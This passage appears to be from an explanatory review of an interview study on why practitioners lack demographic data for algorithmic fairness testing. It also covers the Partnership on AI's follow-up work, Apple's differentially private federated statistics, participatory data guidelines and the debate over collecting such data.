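Somebody therefore has to choose, but one manager said that "almost nobody feels like they have the authority" to do so. Some teams used written feedback from clients and users to find out whom their systems were failing. Following the law's categories was simplest, but these often left out groups that practitioners considered important. One researcher recalled showing the policy team that a product worked badly for a certain group. The team replied that there was no policy about that group and asked why anyone would test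 for it. A substantial minority of participants had shelved work on such groups.

The demographic categories that teams usually chose also reflected American concerns. The same manager described a focus on race, ethnicity, gender and perhaps sexual orientation, and called the company's understanding of other countries "pretty rudimentary". Some companies brought in local experts, but often only where discrimination law required them to consider the subject. Convenience also mattered. A telecom manager said the team prioritized gender because it wasn't allowed to collect the other data. This is understandable, but a system that treats genders fairly may still be unfair to some racial groups.

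### Keeping the data to its purpose

Practitioners in less regulated industries worried that users would not believe their promises about demographic data. A few themselves doubted that data for fairness tests would be kept out of other uses. Andrus and colleagues don't explain these doubts, but companies have an obvious commercial reason to reuse the data. According to Bogen, LinkedIn infers the age and gender of all its users, mainly for personalization and advertising, and also uses the results for fairness work. A company could do the reverse and start using its fairness data for personalization and advertising.

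One consultant suggested that outside auditors could require companies to make public, enforceable commitments to use the data only to fight discrimination. Another participant wanted companies to give users at least a summary of what the tests found. Without one, users who hand over their data can't tell whether anyone ran the tests.

### Acting on what a test finds

Practitioners also hesitated to fight for data when they did not know what they would do with the results. Researchers had published many techniques for reducing bias, but participants knew of few good examples in real products. It was often unclear which harms a technique was meant to reduce. Participants in hiring and finance were more confident because they had established standards to aim for, such as the four-fifths rule.

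It was also hard to predict which changes a company would accept. Company fairness policies, where they existed, generally called for treating every group the same, either by equalizing a performance measure or by ignoring demographic data. Several participants described hate-speech classifiers that flagged every text containing the N-word. This applies the same rule to everyone, but it treats every writer as non-Black. One social media employee wanted the freedom to treat historically marginalized groups "with more care", though American discrimination law may make that risky.

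Healthcare participants, who could intervene at any point in treatment, had more options. At one organization, a model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, for people who spoke English as a second language. The team looked for the cause instead of adjusting the model, and found that part of the problem was a lack of Spanish-language material about sepsis. The remedy was to provide some. Andrus and colleagues do not report whether patients then did better. The team could find the problem only because it had a record of each patient's language, which a company trying to avoid discrimination might well have deleted.

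## What did the authors recommend, and how was the study received?

Andrus and colleagues did not think the next step was simply to make demographic data easier to collect. Many of the obstacles participants described were also reasons to question whether a company should have the data at all. Loosening privacy law would let a company ask users about their race, but it would give users who distrust the company no more reason to answer. A company that collects the data without knowing what it would do about bias puts people's privacy at risk for little benefit.

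Andrus and colleagues compared the push for fairness data with disputes over racial data in the response to COVID-19. Opponents argued that without a strong commitment to reducing health inequalities, the data would be more likely to be used to blame disadvantaged communities for their own poor health. The authors expected a hasty push for fairness data to go wrong in a similar way, making a system look fixed without addressing the causes of discrimination. Their most practical advice was that before collecting data, an organization should decide the goal of its fairness work and how to give its teams the power to reach it.

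### Changing the law, the method or who decides

They considered legal change, privacy-preserving methods and a larger role for data subjects, and saw problems with all of them.

The authors wanted legal change to start with clear exceptions in privacy law for fairness testing. Lawmakers could let companies do the testing themselves, or set up official third parties to hold the data or carry out audits. An exception would remove only one reason for companies to refuse, and discrimination law doesn't necessarily give them a reason to use the data, so the authors wanted any exception to come with updated protections against algorithmic discrimination. Lawmakers and regulators have since handled the two separately. Article 4a widened the exception in Europe, while the new Regulation B weakened discrimination law in American lending. The authors also wanted practitioners to help write the rules,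 because even in hiring, where the law already provided for collecting demographic data, participants struggled with outdated categories. Practitioners know where the categories fail, although their employers would have an interest in keeping the rules weak.

Privacy-preserving methods could allow testing where people don't trust the company. A more trusted third party might collect the data and run the tests, or the data might stay encrypted or on people's own devices. But a third party also takes over the hard decisions. Suppose it tells a company that its hiring model selects group B at 0.6 times the rate of group A. Someone had to choose which groups to compare, and now someone has to decide whether to retrain the model or drop it. The third party probably knows less about the product than the company does, and may have no power to change it. If the company isn't much interested either,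 these questions may go unanswered.

The authors were most hopeful about involving data subjects. People who have a say in how a company uses their data may be more willing to consent and to answer accurately, and they can help decide which groups matter and what would count as a remedy. Andrus and colleagues thought this would ease most of the practitioners' concerns, but admitted it would be difficult and costly. This proposal also has the least evidence behind it, since only a few participants said they were trying to work this closely with data subjects, and the authors did not interview any data subjects themselves.

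### What the Partnership on AI did next

In March 2021, the Partnership on AI held a workshop at the FAccT conference where the authors presented their study. According to its report *Knowing the Risks*, attendees mainly struggled with knowing what they owed to data subjects, getting data of decent quality, and deciding where to draw the lines between groups. All three problems had come up in the study's interviews. The organizers then asked what it would take to support an imaginary "data coalition" that gave people control over their sensitive data. Attendees thought it would need consistent government backing. Some also doubted that letting individuals "vote" with their data would change much, because it would reinforce the individualism of data-driven institutions.

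A second session took place that June at RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology. Participants discussed pairs of risks, one from using demographic data and one from not using it. They broadly agreed that the risks of using it were more manageable, which puts them closer to favoring collection than Andrus and colleagues. But several wanted an independent third party, possibly a nonprofit, to collect and manage the data.

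Partnership on AI's white paper, *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences*, covered both kinds of risk. It also discussed an objection that the interview study had barely touched, that some systems may do more harm by existing than by being biased. Its example was the risk scores that courts use to decide whether to hold someone before trial. Most of the debate had been about whether the scores were biased, but a more basic question was whether to jail people based on statistical correlations at all. Collecting demographic data to improve such a system could distract from that question.

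Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, focused on the risks of collecting demographic data. They drew on the interview study to explain why the data was missing, and developed its doubts about privacy-preserving methods. Encryption and anonymization can make it hard to trace data back to a person, but they give that person no say in what data exists or how a company uses it. Andrus and Villeneuve therefore looked at ways for people to govern their data collectively, including data cooperatives, whose members pool their data and manage it together, and data trusts, in which an independent trustee manages it for them.

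A cooperative or trust could let members choose the categories and help define fairness, which would be a more concrete form of the study's third proposal. Neither would protect everyone, because a company could use members' data to draw conclusions about similar people who never joined. Andrus and Villeneuve also thought that cooperatives and trusts were unlikely to form without outside pressure on companies to cooperate.

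### Apple's attempt

The Partnership on AI next looked at a privacy-preserving method in use. In 2022, Apple introduced a feature that lets people in some US states store a driver's license or state ID on their phones. To check whether the approval process worked equally well for different groups, Apple asked users at the end of setup to share demographic information such as age range or sex. Sharing was optional, users could withdraw at any time, and Apple used the data for only 90 days.

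Apple handled the answers with a method called differentially private federated statistics. Villeneuve, Park and McCullough examined this method with the help of 38 experts in their report *Eyes Off My Data*. "Federated" means that the analyst sends a question to people's devices, each device computes an answer, and the analyst sees only the combined results. "Differentially private" means that the system adds random noise so that nobody can learn much about any one person from the results. The noise can be added on each device or later on a central server. Villeneuve, Park and McCullough recommend adding it on the device, because users then don't have to trust the company with their raw data.

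A number called epsilon, or ε, controls the noise. Changing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε gives more privacy and less accuracy. Suppose each phone in a group reports whether its owner's application failed, but sometimes sends the opposite answer. With ε = 1, it sends the true answer with probability e / (1 + e), or about 73%, and the false one 27% of the time. If 10% of applications in the group really failed, the expected share of reported failures is

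0.10 × 0.73 + 0.90 × 0.27 = 0.316.

The analyst knows how much noise there is and can remove its average effect: (0.316 − 0.27) / (0.73 − 0.27) = 0.10. But the noise still makes the estimate less certain. With 10,000 people in the group, the standard error is about 1 percentage point. With 100 people it is about 10 points, compared with 3 points without the noise, so the analyst could hardly tell a failure rate of 10% from one of 20%.

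The method therefore works worst for small groups, which are often the ones fairness teams worry about most. Raising ε makes the results for these groups more accurate but gives less privacy to their members, who may have more to fear from exposure. Deleting data quickly also makes it harder to get accurate results for small groups. In an example from Villeneuve and colleagues, 20 of 500 people belong to a small religious sect. If the company keeps data for only 30 days, all 20 may have to agree to share theirs in the same month for the analysis to produce accurate results about them.

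The experts approved of several of Apple's choices, including the 90-day limit. They also concluded that privacy protection alone could not address all the risks of collecting demographic data, let alone those of algorithmic bias. That conclusion supports the study's warning that a technical method does not settle which groups or remedies to choose.

The case is weaker evidence that such methods can get companies the data they lack. Practitioners in the interview study mostly lacked data on race, not on age or sex. The report was not meant to judge how well the method worked for Apple, so it leaves open whether the test found any bias. An employee of Apple, one of the Partnership on AI's funders, was on the Partnership's board when the report first came out.

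### Guidelines for involving data subjects

The proposal to involve data subjects led to guidelines that a working group drafted between January 2023 and March 2024. In *Participatory and Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines*, McCullough and Villeneuve ask organizations to let people describe their own identities, to define fairness with them, to seek consent repeatedly, and to focus on the groups most at risk. The guidelines cover the process from planning a test to deleting the records.

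For the planning stage, the recommended practice is to involve affected communities directly and give them a way to contest whether the system should exist. The baseline requirement is only to consider their views indirectly, for example through a literature review, so a company can meet it without speaking to anyone affected by its system.

McCullough and Villeneuve acknowledge that letting people identify themselves takes more time and money than inferring their groups, and that strict consent rules can leave too few people for some analyses. They also warn of "participation washing", where an organization consults people mainly to claim their approval. Larger organizations will find the guidelines easier to follow, but they can also most easily pay for a consultation that changes nothing.

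### Should organizations collect the data?

The case for collecting demographic data starts from the fact that discrimination continues even when nobody measures it. *The Privacy-Bias Trade-Off* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examined the US government's late attempt to measure it. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to collect only the personal information they need. In 2021, President Biden ordered agencies to assess whether their programs treated groups equitably (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025). Of the 25 agencies that filed plans in response to Biden's order, 21 named missing demographic data as a substantial barrier. Eight planned to change their public forms and four to link existing records, but 13 described their plans only partially or generically.

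These are the agencies' own accounts, and an agency with little interest in the question could easily blame the data, but they are consistent with what company practitioners told Andrus and colleagues. The obstacles were also often less strict than a ban. In a 2018 survey of federal agencies, 47 of 79 respondents said laws against sharing data limited their ability to link records, while 66 said other regulations and policies made it difficult.

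Gupta and colleagues also found that avoiding the question of race did not always keep race out of the records. As late as 2022, the Department of Agriculture was filling in missing answers by "visual observation", meaning staff looked at people and guessed. Opponents of collection worry about this kind of misclassification, which happened here because the department lacked people's own answers.

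On the other side, Andrus and Villeneuve pointed to the risks that arise once data has been collected. The US government built a tool called PATTERN to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide their rehabilitation. In March 2020, the government told the Bureau of Prisons to use the tool to help decide whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic, though it wasn't designed for this. Government agencies can also ask companies for data. Fear of exposure changes what people are willing to share. Far fewer users of the dating app Grindr disclosed their HIV status after learning that the company had passed this information to analytics firms.

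Andrus and Villeneuve also worried that whoever holds the data gets to define bias. Insurers, for example, made "actuarial fairness" a normal standard, under which they can fairly charge people more if their demographic group has a higher statistical risk. Others might call this discrimination. A company that chooses both the groups and the measure of fairness can adjust its system until it meets that measure, without treating anyone much better.

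Gupta and colleagues propose separating the unit that tests for bias from the unit that runs the program, to reduce the risk of misuse. For example, the Treasury's Office of Tax Analysis could receive census data on race while the tax agency's auditors could not. This would make it harder for an auditor to single people out by race, but a later government could still change the rules, and the organization being tested would still choose the fairness measure.

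Andrus and Villeneuve argue that hidden discrimination can be found without large datasets, through interviews and small-scale data collection. They are right, but these methods are better at discovering a problem than at showing how large it is, and a selection-rate test like the four-fifths rule needs numbers. Refusing to collect demographic data also doesn't keep race or gender out of a system, because an algorithm can still pick them up through proxies, as one RightsCon participant pointed out.

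Bogen, writing for the Center for Democracy & Technology, took a position between the two, arguing that missing data should neither stop organizations from testing nor serve as "a blanket justification for widespread or incautious data collection efforts". Some tests need no data about real people's demographics. A company can compare results between postal codes, or give its résumé scanner fictional applications that are identical except for names common in different communities. If the scanner scores them differently, the company has found a problem before it affects real applicants. But a test that varies only names would miss a model that could disadvantage a group through something else, such as gaps in employment.

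The two sides mainly disagree about what has to be in place before demographic data is collected. Safeguards take time, and people may suffer discrimination in the meantime. The case for going ahead seems strongest in fields like hiring, where the law already sets a standard that employers can't replace with their own. It is weaker for a social media company that makes money from profiling its users and would be free to decide what counts as fair. The Stanford evidence is less relevant there because it comes from government agencies.

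### Later research and the study's influence

Michael Madaio and colleagues reported some of the same problems in a 2022 study based on interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. The practitioners were designing evaluations to compare a system's performance across groups, and they had trouble choosing the groups and collecting suitable datasets. This supports Andrus and colleagues' findings, although the sample covered far fewer companies. Madaio and colleagues also described how teams favored paying customers over marginalized groups because of business priorities, which helps explain why companies put other goals ahead of so many requests for fairness data.

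In 2025, Juliette Zaccour, Reuben Binns and Luc Rocher tested how limits on data affect outside auditors, a group the interview study had found to be especially short of data. They simulated audits of systems that predicted reoffending and healthcare coverage, giving the auditors different kinds of access. Anonymizing or cutting down individual records could greatly increase the errors in measured gaps between groups. The privacy protections that make a company willing to share data may therefore contribute to wrong audit results.

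The study's influence is easiest to document inside the Partnership on AI. Andrus and Villeneuve built directly on its findings, and Villeneuve and colleagues referred readers to it for a full account of the barriers. The list of risks in the guidelines came mainly from the white paper, which had drawn on the study. Some of the apparent agreement elsewhere comes from the same circle of people. Bogen took part in the expert discussions about Apple's method, and the Center for Democracy & Technology was in the working group for the guidelines.

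The paper's influence on Alice Xiang's later work at Sony AI is less certain. In November 2025, Xiang and colleagues released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, a set of more than 10,000 photographs of nearly 2,000 people for testing image systems for bias. The people in it gave informed consent, received payment, described their own characteristics and can withdraw their images. This closely resembles the consent and self-description that the 2021 paper favored, and the shared author makes a connection likely but does not prove one. Developers can use the photographs to find out whether a model works worse for some groups, but a company still can't use them to learn how its product affects its own users, which was the hardest part of the original problem.
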